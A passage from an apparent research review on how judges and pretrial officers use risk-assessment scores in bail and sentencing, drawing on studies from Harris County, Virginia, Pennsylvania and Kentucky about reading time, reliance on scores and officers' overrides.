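Several existing methods could measure how long judges spend on a case with and without scores. In a weighted caseload study, which courts use to work out how many judges they need, judges log their time for some weeks and analysts convert the logs into average minutes for each type of case. These averages mix cases in which the score mattered with cases in which it didn't. They would help only if a court ran the study before and after adopting a score and changed nothing else in between. Time diaries have the same limit and also rely on busy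 people to write down what they did. The access log of an electronic filing system would be more precise because it records which documents a judge opened and when, though a judge can leave a document open without reading it.

Even studies that simply time court sessions are rare. The Minnesota State Court Administrator's Office described its 2024 study as the first known to examine how hearing and scheduling practices relate to the length of hearings and to how much of a session judges spend outside hearings.

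Hearing length is a poor measure of reading time, and one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a judge reads each file for 3 minutes and then holds a 5-minute hearing. After the court adopts a score, she reads for only 1 minute, but the hearing grows to 5.5 minutes because the pretrial officer reads the score aloud and the lawyers argue about it. An observer in the courtroom would record that she spends more time on each case, although her total has fallen from 8 minutes to 6.5.

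A lottery like the one in Dane County would settle the matter if the court also measured reading time in both halves. It would have to be large, because the time judges need varies so much from case to case. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is

cases needed in each half = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)².

If times have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread around the average) of 4 minutes, detecting a half-minute change takes 1,024 cases with the score and another 1,024 without it. The formula for each group is 16 × (4 ÷ 0.5)². The 2022 observers in Illinois timed 148 hearings in all.

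### Tired judges and rushed judges

Hearing length would be a good measure of the time judges spend on a case in a court where they see nothing in advance. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) describes such a court in a large, unnamed American city. Judges there generally learn the details of a case only when the arraignment, the city's term for the first appearance, begins. The study analyzes 96,318 arraignments before 41 judges between 2010 and 2015. It studies decision fatigue, the idea that making one decision after another makes later decisions worse, so it uses the time of day of each arraignment, not its length.

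After adjusting for the charge, the criminal record and other differences between cases, Shroff and Vamvourellis found that release rates fell by about 6 percentage points between 10 a.m. and 1 p.m., and by about 6 points between 6 p.m. and 9:15 p.m. They found no decline in the sessions after lunch and dinner. Before adjustment, release rates dropped by almost 20 points between 9 and 11 a.m., which could suggest that judges tire quickly, but most of that drop disappeared with the adjustment because the mix of cases also changed over the morning.

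Meal breaks are a cleaner test because chance largely determines whether a case comes up just before or just after lunch. If judges were worn out by 1 p.m., release rates should have recovered after lunch. The rate rose by only 0.5 points, with an uncertainty range from a 2-point fall to a 3-point rise. A well-known study of Israeli parole hearings found a 60-point swing around breaks, but other researchers have attributed that pattern to differences between the cases, such as whether the prisoner had a lawyer.

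These results are evidence against exhaustion as a major influence on release decisions, but they are much weaker evidence about haste. A judge who has 4 minutes for every case is equally rushed all day, so her release rate would stay flat even if she never had time to assess anybody properly. A judge's attention can also fade without changing whom she releases. In a study of 284 New Jersey cases cited by Shroff and Vamvourellis, Torres and Williams found some evidence that fatigue affected how much judges engaged with defendants and how high they set bail, but none that it affected how often they departed from the prosecutor's recommendation.

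### How individual decisions were without scores

A score can displace a judge's own assessment only to the extent that the judge was making one. In Harris County before its reforms, there was little individual assessment to displace. The county used a bail schedule that started at $500 for a misdemeanor and rose in $500 steps based on the charge and the person's record. According to Smith, hearing officers in 2015 set bail below the scheduled amount in 7.2% of cases and above it in 10.7%, so they followed the schedule about 82% of the time. Judges could review the amount on the next business day but changed it in fewer than 1% of misdemeanor cases. The federal court concluded that neither the hearing officers nor the judges were assessing people individually.

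Older research found something similar in courts without such a list. In Ebbesen and Konecni's study, for example, judges appeared to follow the prosecutor. Dhami and Ayton modeled British bail decisions as "fast and frugal" trees, which check a few facts in a fixed order and stop as soon as one of them settles the matter. If the first question in such a tree is whether the prosecutor opposes release, and a yes leads straight to jail, then a steady job, a sick child and ten years without an arrest make no difference, because the judge never considers them. Modeling judges this way is a much stronger claim than saying they give the prosecutor's view a lot of weight.

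The arraignment data only partly fit this picture. Prosecutors asked for unconditional release in 23% of cases, and judges agreed 99% of the time. Prosecutors asked for money bail in 76% of cases, but judges set it in only 57% of those, and rarely in the amount requested. So judges had a real choice mainly when prosecutors asked for bail, and something other than the prosecutor's request must explain why they refused 43% of those requests.

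### Small formulas in Harris County

*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what else judges respond to, using 22,361 Harris County cases that 21 magistrates decided between 2020 and 2025. By then, the ODonnell Consent Decree had settled the lawsuit and given magistrates, also called hearing officers, more discretion. Most people arrested for misdemeanors now go home without a bail hearing. The study covers harder cases, including those of people accused of domestic violence and people arrested while already on pretrial release. In each case, the magistrate decided whether to grant a personal bond, which requires no payment in advance.

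The researchers first used a computer to search for simple decision trees that reproduced each magistrate's decisions from facts such as age, pending cases and previous warrants. They kept every tree that performed nearly as well as the best one. The best trees matched between 61% and 99% of decisions, depending on the magistrate. The researchers then removed the cases that all of a magistrate's trees got wrong, about 18% of the total, and fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining cases that reached every answer within five questions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of decisions.

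That last figure overstates how formulaic the magistrates were, because the researchers had already removed the cases that fitted worst. Suppose a tree gets 780 of 1,000 decisions right. If 180 of its 220 errors are then removed from the data, its accuracy rises from 78% to 95% (780 of 820), though neither the tree nor the magistrate has changed. Manchanda and colleagues remove these cases because missing or wrong data could distort their estimates of which facts matter. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the discarded cases are the most useful ones in the study for judging how individual the decisions were.

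The accuracy figures have another weakness, which the study handles better. Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would have looked accurate. The study therefore also reports balanced accuracy, which gives the two outcomes equal weight, and the results are similar. For the magistrate labeled Judge 4, the tree's ordinary accuracy is 92% and its balanced accuracy is 93%.

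Each magistrate seemed to use a different formula. Age mattered for all 21 and the number of previous warrants for 19, but the other important facts varied. Decision trees that reproduced Judge 16's decisions with an error rate of about 6% did far worse on the cases of Judges 1 and 8. The facts that mattered for most magistrates also resemble the ones the PSA counts, which is one reason agreement rates overstate how much magistrates rely on it.

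These magistrates may have had risk scores. Before each hearing, the county's pretrial staff gave them a report on the person's circumstances and a recommendation on whether to grant a personal bond. Manchanda and colleagues do not state whether the report contained a risk score. If the staff used a small formula to make their recommendations, the decisions of a magistrate who simply followed those recommendations would also fit a small formula.

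### Whether a predictable judge has read the file

A close fit to a formula does not show how much a magistrate read. Two magistrates could each decide 1,000 cases and match a simple formula in 920 of them. One might read everything and depart from the formula in the other 80 cases because of something in the file, while the other reads only the charge and the criminal record and departs from it because she is tired, misremembers a date or dislikes someone. A study of outcomes would find that the formula predicts both magistrates' decisions with 92% accuracy. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to time their reading or look closely at each magistrate's 80 exceptions.

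Judges can also have a considered reason for following a rule. Some Harris County magistrates tended to grant personal bonds to people whom the immigration authorities had asked the jail to hold. The magistrates' written notes indicated that they expected those authorities to deal with the person anyway, although in a decision tree this looks like a mechanical response to one fact.

The length of written reasons is an imperfect guide, however, because it can depend on how much space the form allows. ODonnell Monitor (2020), the first report of the team that oversees the Harris County settlement, found that the standard form had about two lines for an explanation. After court administrators expanded the space to 1,000 words, the rulings became longer and more detailed. Hearing officers also blamed overlapping schedules for rushed decisions, and the administrators spaced out the hearings starting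 August 31, 2020. Comparing hearing times before and after that date would show how much of the haste came from the schedule.

The ODonnell Monitor was fairly confident that officers were already exercising real judgment. In 579 hearing cases from the spring and early summer of 2020, 270 people received personal bonds, so officers were far from demanding money in every case. But 171 of those bonds came under a Texas law that requires release on bond when a person charged with a misdemeanor has spent 24 hours in jail without a probable cause hearing. Those 171 bonds are weak evidence that anyone had weighed the facts, because the law required release after the delay.

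Better evidence comes from the cases that the 2026 study set aside. Manchanda and colleagues read the paperwork for 100 of them and found an explanation every time. In one, a man had missed court, which would normally count against him, but he told the magistrate that he had been in custody elsewhere, and he got a personal bond. In another example, two men faced the same charge of assaulting a family member, and the magistrate gave one a personal bond but refused it to the other, whose violence had been much worse. In these decisions, the magistrate responded to facts missing from the data, as independent assessment requires. Other cases were clerical errors, such as a form with two contradictory boxes ticked. Manchanda and colleagues do not report how many cases were of each kind, so the share of exceptions that came from a magistrate's attention to the person is unknown.

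## What judges say and do with scores

Researchers have interviewed judges, watched them in court and asked them to think aloud while deciding sample cases, because hearing times and court records do not show which part of a file a judge looked at first or whether a score changed her mind. Many judges describe the risk score as one piece of information among several. Some admit to relying on it when they have not read the file. In Pennsylvania, judges almost completely ignored their sentencing instrument.

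### Short of time in four bail courts

The most detailed account is Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), based on video interviews with 27 of the 61 judges who were handling first appearances in four large urban counties. The article calls the counties Northwest, Midwest, South and West. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in Midwest County and interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders for background. Each county had its own instrument. Midwest County's used only age, charges and criminal record, while the others also used facts such as drug use or employment.

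People who worked in these courts said hearings lasted from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often about five. Until a hearing began, judges had only the police account of the arrest. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Smith got the reports just as the case came up. In three of the counties, judges also complained of a shortage of public defenders, which left many defendants with no one to present the facts in their favor.

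Judge Johnson of Midwest County had championed risk scores because he saw them as neutral. The prosecutor and the defense lawyer each argued for one side, and he wanted guidance that came from neither.

Judge Brown said that when he has time and sees a high score, he looks for what produced it and then decides whether he agrees with the recommendation. But when he has run into court without preparing and opens the file with the defendant already in front of him, he said, he turns straight to the score because he can't go through the rest of the file.

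This is the clearest admission in the research that a score can replace reading the file. It is believable because a judge has little reason to invent a story about not reading his files. Judge Brown describes the score as both the "speed bump" that DeMichele and colleagues hoped for and the shortcut that critics fear, and says the difference depends on how much time he has. But he is one judge describing his own habits, and Esthappan does not count how many other judges did the same or how often Judge Brown was that rushed.

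The judge uses the score to guess what the prosecutor will ask for, so that he knows whether to expect a dispute. As Esthappan prints the remark, he takes a high score to mean that the prosecutor probably won't ask for detention, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Esthappan substituted "high score" for the judge's own words, which may have reversed his meaning.

To save time, a judge may take a prosecutor's silence as a sign that a case is simple, because a prosecutor who wants someone in jail will normally explain why. But a low score may have discouraged the prosecutor from seeking detention, as the New Jersey Attorney General complained. In that case both of them have relied on the score, and perhaps neither has read the file closely.

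### Very high and very low scores

Judge Williams distrusted her county's instrument because some of its information came from defendants and the criminal record was sometimes incomplete. She still used the scores, but only when they were very high or very low. She said she learned little from a middle score because it put the person where she would have expected most people to be.

For *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues asked eight sitting judges from two states to think aloud while deciding the cases of invented defendants. The judges had an average of 16 years on the bench, and all worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). One said they would simply accept a recommendation at either end of the scale, but would go back to the individual risk factors for scores of 3, 4 or 5.

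These two accounts fit the idea that judges use scores to save time on clear cases. The judge in the think-aloud study reads more when the score is in the middle, which is where the saved time should go under this theory. Judge Williams, however, said only that middle scores did not help her. She may read those files more carefully, or she may decide them as quickly as the others, based on the charge.

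### What eight judges looked at first

Among these studies, the think-aloud sessions come closest to recording the order in which judges take in a case. Yacoby and colleagues gave each judge a defendant's charge, age, race and risk factors, along with the PSA scores and a recommendation. The judges first looked at whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanor and at the violence flag. They then scanned the risk factors for anything odd and, if they found nothing, moved on to the recommendation.

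Several judges said they paid little attention to the scores. One reported not spending much time on the PSA, said the same of colleagues they had talked to, and called the tool invalid for domestic violence cases. Another had "pretty much disregarded the risk scores" but glanced at the assessment.

Disregarding the score in this way does not necessarily make a decision more independent. One judge said that the most important things on the page were pending charges, missed court dates and violent offenses. The PSA counts all three, so a judge who ignores the score but relies on these facts will often reach the same decision the score would have supported.

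Yacoby and colleagues mainly studied whether explanations would help judges use the PSA well. After each decision, they showed the judge which single changes to the defendant's record would have produced a different recommendation. At first, the judges thought these changes had really happened. One thought a man with two missed court dates now had only one. Once the judges understood the changes were hypothetical, they ignored them, and extra training for the last four judges did not change this.

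This makes sense from a judge's point of view, because she has to decide about the person in front of her, and that person's record has not changed. The explanations covered the instrument and would have shown her, for example, how far a single pending charge could raise Mr. Reed's recommendation. Only one of the eight judges said a large jump would be a reason to question the recommendation. If other judges think the same way, telling them more about how a score works may not lead them to check it.

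The sessions are poor evidence of how judges use scores when they are rushed. Judges averaged 4.4 cases in about an hour, or one every 14 minutes including the instructions, and knew that researchers were listening. A judge who looks through all the risk factors under these conditions may still go straight to the score on a busy afternoon.

### Citing the score and setting it aside

A judge can also use a score after making a decision. Judge Hall told Esthappan that when a victim wants a defendant locked up, he sometimes cites the score as his reason for setting a bond instead. He may have read the whole file and decided on his own, in which case the score affects only the explanation he gives in court.

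In Midwest County, most hearings that Esthappan watched began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When judges went against a score, they said they were doing so "despite" the score and added a few routine words about the case. Mentions of the score are therefore a poor measure of reliance, since judges mentioned it both when they followed it and when they did not.

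Judge Garcia rejected some scores as too high and others as too low. In one case she described, a 62-year-old man charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack had a high score because of his long record. She refused to follow the resulting recommendation for maximum conditions or electronic monitoring. She also thought scores were too low for people caught with extended magazines, which let a gun fire more rounds without reloading.

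Several months after the interview, Esthappan watched Judge Garcia in court. Garcia decided six cases in half an hour, using the same script as other judges. The seventh defendant faced a felony battery charge involving an extended magazine. When the public defender pointed to the defendant's low score, Garcia interrupted and ordered detention.

This is one of the few instances where a researcher could compare what a judge said with what she did, and the two matched. Her decision also depended on a fact that the score omitted, which is one sign of independent assessment. But she cut off the defense lawyer mid-argument. If she decides every case with an extended magazine this way, she is applying a rule of her own, which may give the defendant's other circumstances as little weight as the score would.

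Judge Miller used the charge to decide when to follow the score. For anyone who was going to get a recognizance bond, Miller advised following the instrument because it was more accurate than a gut feeling. In other cases a judge might need to depart from it, as a driver sometimes has to take over from a Tesla's autopilot. On this account, the judge forms a view about release first and relies on the score mainly in cases where it is unlikely to change that view.

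Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively, and that this mainly helped them justify punitive decisions. The claim that they were selective is well supported. The claim about punitive decisions is harder to accept on the interviews alone, because Judge Hall used the score to avoid jailing someone and Judge Garcia's harshest decision went against a score. This second claim rests partly on the blame judges face for releasing people, and Esthappan did not compare what judges said with a systematic record of whom they detained.

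Fear of criticism can give a judge a reason to read more of the file, whatever the score, rather than take shortcuts. Judge Thomas prepared carefully for hearings because the prosecutor might leave something out. The judge claimed not to care what the public thought of a decision, but did care about seeming inattentive.

### Judges who approve of the instrument

Interviews with a few dozen people cannot show how common these attitudes are. For *What Do Criminal Justice Professionals Think About Risk Assessment at Pretrial?* (2019), DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues surveyed judges, prosecutors, defenders and pretrial staff in 30 jurisdictions. Esthappan reports that 63% of the judges said they always or often agreed with the scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations.

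If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% usually decided in line with the recommendations but did not usually agree with the scores. Some may have been deferring, while others may have doubted the prediction but accepted the response recommended by the local framework. Because the survey measures only how often judges remember agreeing, it can't show how much they relied on the scores or recommendations.

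DeMichele and colleagues also interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early. All saw at least some value in it. The most enthusiastic liked that it quickly brought together the facts they already cared about, such as missed court dates and violence, which helped "on a busy calendar." But these judges also tended to say that the PSA only confirmed what they had already decided and was most useful for younger and less experienced colleagues.

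Judges in other studies also thought it was their colleagues who needed the help. Judges in Pennsylvania often said that a sentencing instrument might be useful to a new judge but not to an experienced one. Nine of the 15 judges interviewed there said that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of the nine included themselves. If judges generally think that their colleagues rely on scores but that they themselves don't, a survey that asks judges about their own reliance will probably underestimate it.

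The judges in the three PSA cities were more specific about when they would depart from a recommendation. In domestic violence cases, they wanted the police report, the victim's statement and any history of violence at home. Some would depart because of a weapons charge or a known mental illness. One objected that the PSA gave very high scores to people repeatedly brought to court for public nuisance offenses, and she thought jailing them achieved nothing. To act on any of these reasons, a judge has to look at something besides the score, though sometimes a glance at the charge is enough.

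### Courts where scores went unused

The sociologist Christin began fieldwork in 2015 in four criminal courts, three in the United States and one in France, and interviewed judges, defense lawyers, probation officers and others. She found that many judges and prosecutors did not use the risk instruments their courts had adopted, according to Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017). Some distrusted the instruments because private companies had built them, and a former prosecutor preferred to look at people's actual behavior.

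Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compares these courts with newsrooms in which managers wanted reporters to follow web traffic figures. In both places she found a gap between what an algorithm is supposed to do and what people do with it, which she calls decoupling. Staff dragged their feet, manipulated the system or criticized it openly. Brayne and Christin's *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), a later article on a police department and a midsized criminal court, attributes the resistance to people's fears that the tools would make their skills less valuable and let managers watch them more closely.

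A researcher who spends months in a court can see whether anyone mentions the score unprompted, which a single interview cannot show. However, she cannot see what judges read in their offices. A judge who resents a score may also still remember it, and Christin's fieldwork would not detect a small influence on the decision.

*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) is the most thorough study of judges disregarding risk scores. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties, as well as probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission, about the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, a sentencing tool the state introduced in July 2020. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case in which it had made a difference. Five judges called it "useless" or "worthless."

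The instrument adds up points for facts such as age and prior convictions, to a maximum of 18, and sorts people into low, typical and high risk. But the judge never sees the total or the category. The sentencing form shows "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, to suggest that the judge order a presentence report, and "NA" if it is typical.

An earlier version would have shown judges the score and how the defendant compared with other people. The commission removed this after receiving more than 100 submissions, most of them hostile and many warning of racial bias. This left only a suggestion to order a report, and the judges already had settled habits about that. Some ordered one after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. Nearly half did not find the reports helpful, partly because in several counties they contained little that a judge could not learn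 by talking to the defendant.

Following the suggestion could also delay sentencing and create more work. A report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail waiting for a short sentence. One judge would not use a computer program as a reason to keep someone there for eight more weeks. Probation officers had received no extra money to write the additional reports and were relieved when judges did not request them.

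Many judges hardly knew the instrument existed. The commission had planned six months of training, but the pandemic began just as the instrument was being introduced. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One didn't believe the county used such an instrument and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview to check. Another was attending an online training session in the background while talking to Pruss.

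Pruss argues that these features of the organization explain why judges disregarded the instrument better than a general distrust of algorithms does. This seems right, because most of the judges favored using risk assessment somewhere in the system and many wanted more data at sentencing. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk instruments preferred the more detailed one that the county's probation officers already used.

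The study is weaker evidence against the idea that judges use scores as shortcuts, because these judges had no score to use. Using the instrument meant reading more, which they declined to do. Some of them might also have ignored a number from 0 to 18 if the form had shown one, but the interviews don't show whether they would have.

### How far to trust what judges say

Judges who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse. Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 17% of them. Some declined because they knew nothing about the risk instrument, and she suspects that the volunteers knew more about such instruments than their colleagues did. That would make their disregard for the instrument more convincing. The sentencing commission's figures, which do not depend on who volunteered, also support her, since judges did not change how often they ordered reports after the instrument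 was introduced.

Esthappan's study included 27 of the 61 judges in the four courts. That share, 44%, is unusually high for a study of judges, but the other 34 could still change the results a lot. Suppose 10 of the 27 had said that they turn to the score when rushed. The share across the four courts would be 16% if none of the other judges did so and 72% if all of them did.

Even honest judges may be wrong about how much scores influence them. Yacoby and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people describe their own reasoning badly, and experiments in which people underestimated how much an algorithm's advice had affected them. They add that judges have a motive to play down the influence of scores, because admitting it could threaten their standing as experts. A judge who sincerely believes she ignores the score may also see no need to check it.

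Despite these problems, judges are probably reliable about simple facts, such as when they receive a file or whether they know where a form shows the recommendation, but they are less reliable about how much a score changed their minds. Interviews are therefore better at showing that a practice exists than at measuring its effect. Judge Brown's account of opening the file at the score deserves more trust than another judge's claim that the score made no difference.

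### Why use differs between courts

The studies cover different stages of a case and gave judges very different things to look at.

| Study | Decision | What judges saw | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esthappan | First appearance | Risk scores from four different instruments | Selective use, including when short of time |
| DeMichele and colleagues | First appearance | PSA scores and a recommendation | Some value, often as confirmation |
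| Yacoby and colleagues | Simulated release decisions | Risk factors, PSA scores and a recommendation | Charge and record first, with some deference |
| Pruss | Sentencing | "Additional Information" or "NA" | Almost no use |

Workload is one likely reason that rushed judges used one instrument while other judges ignored another. At a first appearance, a judge with five minutes and a thin file can save time by using the score. In Pennsylvania, a judge who followed the instrument had to order a report, wait weeks for it and then read it. *Artificial intelligence and real decisions* (2024), a study of how judges deliberate, also predicts that caseload pressure will tempt judges to use predictive systems, but did not test this.

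Workload cannot be the whole explanation, because judges who are given the same PSA disagree about whether to look at it. A busy judge who does not trust the score can still save time by going by the charge, which the judges in the think-aloud study read first. Judges who ignore scores may therefore have kept an older shortcut.

Judges' trust in the people who prepare the scores also seems to matter. Esthappan found more skepticism in South County, where judges hardly knew the pretrial officers, than in counties where judges and officers worked together closely. How well judges understand the scores matters too. One judge in the think-aloud study thought the PSA's score for new criminal arrest described the current charge, and could not see how a man with a single charge had scored a 2. According to Pruss's summary of Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* (2020), judges in Virginia differed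 widely in how well they understood risk assessment and in whether they followed it.

Courts may also push judges toward the score without meaning to. A judge in the think-aloud study said that PSA trainers had asked judges to defer to the recommendations so that researchers could evaluate them, and this judge often did so even when a recommendation seemed demanding for the defendant. One of the researchers, who had attended the training, instead remembered the trainers saying that judges kept full discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the PSA if judges never followed it.

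In *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making*, Knes, Lowder and colleagues (2025) examine why judges may not regularly follow pretrial instruments, a question they say few studies have addressed. In *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025) compare how people in different courtroom roles perceive risk and the usefulness of scores. A court could separate the effect of what judges see from the effect of their workload by showing the same judges only a score in some weeks and only the underlying facts in others, while keeping the number of cases per session the same.

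## The staff who prepare scores and case files before the judge sees them

Before a judge opens a file, a pretrial officer has often interviewed the defendant, chosen how to record facts that don't fit the form well, and decided whether to endorse the recommendation. Even a judge who reads every page may not know what the officer left out or could have answered differently. Studies that measure only the judge's time and decisions miss the officer's part in the assessment.

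Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people about this work for *Overriding (In)justice*. Twenty-six were pretrial supervisors, data analysts and similar staff in 11 states. The other 48 were in Virginia, where every pretrial agency uses the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) and the same state database. She also shadowed officers and watched bail hearings in eight jurisdictions. Her Virginia interviews included 16 public defenders but only one judge, so the study provides much stronger evidence about what officers do than about how judges respond.

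### When no interview takes place

Unlike the PSA, the VPRAI requires an interview, so a defendant who isn't interviewed doesn't get a score. Virginia's pretrial officers hold the interview inside the jail and depend on correctional officers to bring the defendant to them.

Some defendants turn down the interview because nobody has explained what it is for. Pretrial officers in one jurisdiction told Riley that jail staff sometimes never offered it, and they suspected the staff of falsely reporting refusals to save themselves trouble. One manager raised the problem with his sheriff but concluded that he could do little about it. Pretrial officers can also decide that someone is too intoxicated or hostile to interview.

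The missing score can then count against the defendant. A public defender told Riley that when a report lists a client as uncooperative, the court uses this against them, even though refusing to talk to an officer has nothing to do with coming to court. Prosecutors and judges can also cite a note about intoxication or hostility as a reason for detention.

A defendant whom pretrial staff could not interview loses any help that a low score would have given. Kentucky law, as published by the National Conference of State Legislatures, requires courts to consider the risk assessment of a "verified and eligible defendant," meaning someone whom pretrial staff could interview, assess and identify. The requirement therefore does not cover a person they could not interview.

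Suppose a woman with a steady job and no record would have had a low score, but a busy correctional officer wrongly reports that she declined the interview. The judge sees no score for her, just as for a man who swore at the pretrial officer and refused to be interviewed. The judge could ask her in a few seconds whether anyone offered her an interview, but would have to suspect a problem to think of asking.

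Missing scores also make judges' decisions harder for researchers to interpret. If judges jail people without scores more often, they may be treating the missing score as a bad sign, or those people may more often have been drunk or aggressive when they arrived. Comparing cases with and without scores cannot separate these explanations unless scores are assigned at random. Riley does not report how often interviews fail or what judges decided in those cases.

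### Choosing the answers

The VPRAI has eight factors. Five concern the charge and the criminal record, and the other three are time at the current address, employment or caregiving, and history of drug abuse. Officers disagree about what some of these mean.

One Virginia officer told Riley that a person needed 20 hours of work a week to count as employed, and that he did not care whether the person paid tax on the income. Another officer in the same agency said the minimum was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count. The first officer would record a man who delivers food for 25 hours a week as employed, and the second would record him as unemployed. If he was near the border between two risk levels, that difference could change the recommendation in his case, and a judge who read "unemployed" would have no reason to question it.

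Drug history is even less clear, because the state manual counts past treatment and past use without saying how far back to look. One officer relied on convictions, counseling and failed drug tests. An officer elsewhere relied only on her conversation with the defendant, whose answers may depend on how well the two get along.

*Risk-Based Pretrial Release Recommendation and Supervision Guidelines* (Danner, VanNostrand and Spruance, 2015) suggests that the drug question matters more than the job question. The study followed 14,382 people under pretrial supervision in Virginia and counted a failure if a person missed court, had a new arrest or broke a release condition. The failure rate was 20.1% for people with a history of drug abuse and 10.4% for the rest. For employment, the rates were 16.5% and 13.3%. Part of the drug gap may come from closer monitoring, though, because a person who has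 to take drug tests has more ways to break a condition.

An instrument that doesn't require an interview avoids some of these problems, but not all. The PSA counts prior violent convictions, so someone has to decide which local offenses are violent. A manager in a rural county told Riley that some counties in her state received finished PSA scores, others received the answers and calculated the scores themselves, and others started from raw data. The state agency had told them all to fill in the software's fields however made most sense to them.

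Officers sometimes change an answer on purpose. One said that when a defendant was on the edge of a release recommendation, he would "go back and play with" the employment and drug answers to see whether the result changed. It usually didn't, but when it did, he sometimes gave the defendant the more favorable answer if he thought it was legitimate. He was judging the defendant much as a judge would, but the court couldn't tell that from the score.

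Kentucky created separate divisions for scoring and court work in 2017, according to *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026). Risk assessment specialists calculate PSA scores, while pretrial services specialists interview defendants, contact judges and attend court. The person who calculates the score therefore has less reason to worry about how a judge or prosecutor will react to it. Riley warns that standardizing the scores this way may only move officers' discretion to a later step, such as the written report.

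### Overriding the recommendation

Virginia's decision-making framework, the Praxis, combines the risk level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation. An officer who disagrees can enter a different one in the state database, with a short written justification for the court. Under state guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations. Some get around this limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and adding aggravating or mitigating facts to the report, so a count of formal overrides understates how often officers try to change the outcome.

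Officers differ widely in how often they override the tool. One told Riley that nobody should override an assessment, because the tool works best when staff apply it as designed. An officer in a neighboring jurisdiction overrode so many recommendations that the state questioned him about it.

The officers' reasons differ too. One opposed release for homeless people who used heroin every day, because she expected them to come back to jail or die. The instrument predicts failures such as missed court dates and new arrests, not overdoses, so she was adding a goal of her own rather than correcting a prediction. Another officer worried about people whose first charge was for something like arson. The instrument treats a clean record as a sign of low risk, but this officer saw it as a lack of information and wanted to attach a release plan.

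Fear of blame was another reason for overriding the score. One officer said he recommended no bond for people charged with rape so that nobody could blame pretrial services for a later crime. He preferred to override the computer and "let the judge override me."

An officer who recommends jail because he expects the judge to make the real decision is relying on the judge's willingness to make it. But the judge may take the recommendation as the honest view of someone who has met the defendant. Releasing the defendant then means going against a professional as well as accepting the risk of a new crime. The officer and the judge might both have chosen release if each had decided alone and without fear of blame.

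### How far judges follow the officers

Danner and colleagues tested whether the Praxis changed what officers recommended. Before their project, Virginia's officers had the VPRAI score but no guidance on turning it into a recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned 29 agencies to four groups, two of which received training and support in using the Praxis. They then studied a year of cases starting in July 2013.

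Officers with Praxis training followed the framework 80% of the time. They were 2.3 times more likely than other officers to recommend release at the first appearance, and judges in their areas released people 1.9 times more often. The lottery makes it likely that the program caused these differences, though 29 agencies is a small sample. The program also trained other people in the local justice systems, so the officers' recommendations may not be the only reason judges released more people.

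In 26,442 cases, the data include both the officer's recommendation and the judge's decision. Judges matched the officers in 76.5% of them, which looks like strong agreement. The published totals allow a more detailed breakdown:

| Officer's recommendation | Judge released | Judge did not release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at first appearance | 2,289 | 5,529 | 7,818 |
| No release at first appearance | 695 | 17,929 | 18,624 |

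Judges followed 96% of the recommendations against release but only 29% of the recommendations for it. "Release" here means release without paying first, so some people in the middle column could still leave jail by posting a secured bond.

These judges were clearly not approving whatever the officers sent them. But the figures cannot show how much the judges relied on the recommendations against release, because judges strict enough to reject most release recommendations would probably have jailed many of the other defendants anyway. They also do not show how long the judges spent on any of these cases.

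### Presenting the result in court

In Virginia, judges and prosecutors can see the officer's report before the hearing. Defendants are often best placed to spot a wrong answer about their job or address. Most of the agencies interviewed for the Mapping Pretrial Injustice project did not mention letting defendants see their own scores, though Ada County, Idaho, did.

One agency in Riley's study states on every report that the VPRAI recommendation is automatic and does not reflect the staff's opinions. It added this disclaimer after prosecutors had made officers feel personally responsible for release recommendations, mostly in cases of domestic violence or child sex offenses. The disclaimer protects the officers, but it may also encourage a judge to give a release recommendation less weight.

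In places without a formal override, staff can influence the judge in other ways. One interviewee described a pretrial director who brought cake to judges' meetings and had her supervisors write a narrative to go with each file. The interviewee complained that these narratives had no basis in science or best practice. But a narrative can include facts that an instrument omits, such as a hospital stay that explains a missed court date. It helps the judge assess the case independently if it provides such facts to weigh and not only the officer's conclusion.

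Pretrial officers have unusual influence in Kentucky, where a judge normally makes the first bail decision by telephone within 24 hours of the person's arrival at the jail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, explains that the judge decides within a few minutes and, because prosecutors do not review these decisions, relies entirely on what the officer presents. Darcy lists what the judge receives: the police citation, the pretrial report with the scores and recommendation, the state court history and any out-of-state record. That is enough for a real assessment, but a few minutes leave the judge little time to read it.

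Judges also influence what staff show them. For some later hearings, Kentucky's pretrial specialists fill in a spreadsheet with the information the judge prefers. A judge who always asks for pending charges and never for scores will get a different summary from a colleague with other preferences.

The way staff present a score may also affect their own recommendations. *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias* cites research from other settings in which presentation changed professionals' decisions, but its authors knew of no earlier study that tested this for pretrial release recommendations.

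### Release without a judge in Kentucky

In Kentucky, pretrial staff release eligible people with low risk scores on their own recognizance without calling a judge. The state phased in this program, called Administrative Release, between 2013 and 2017.

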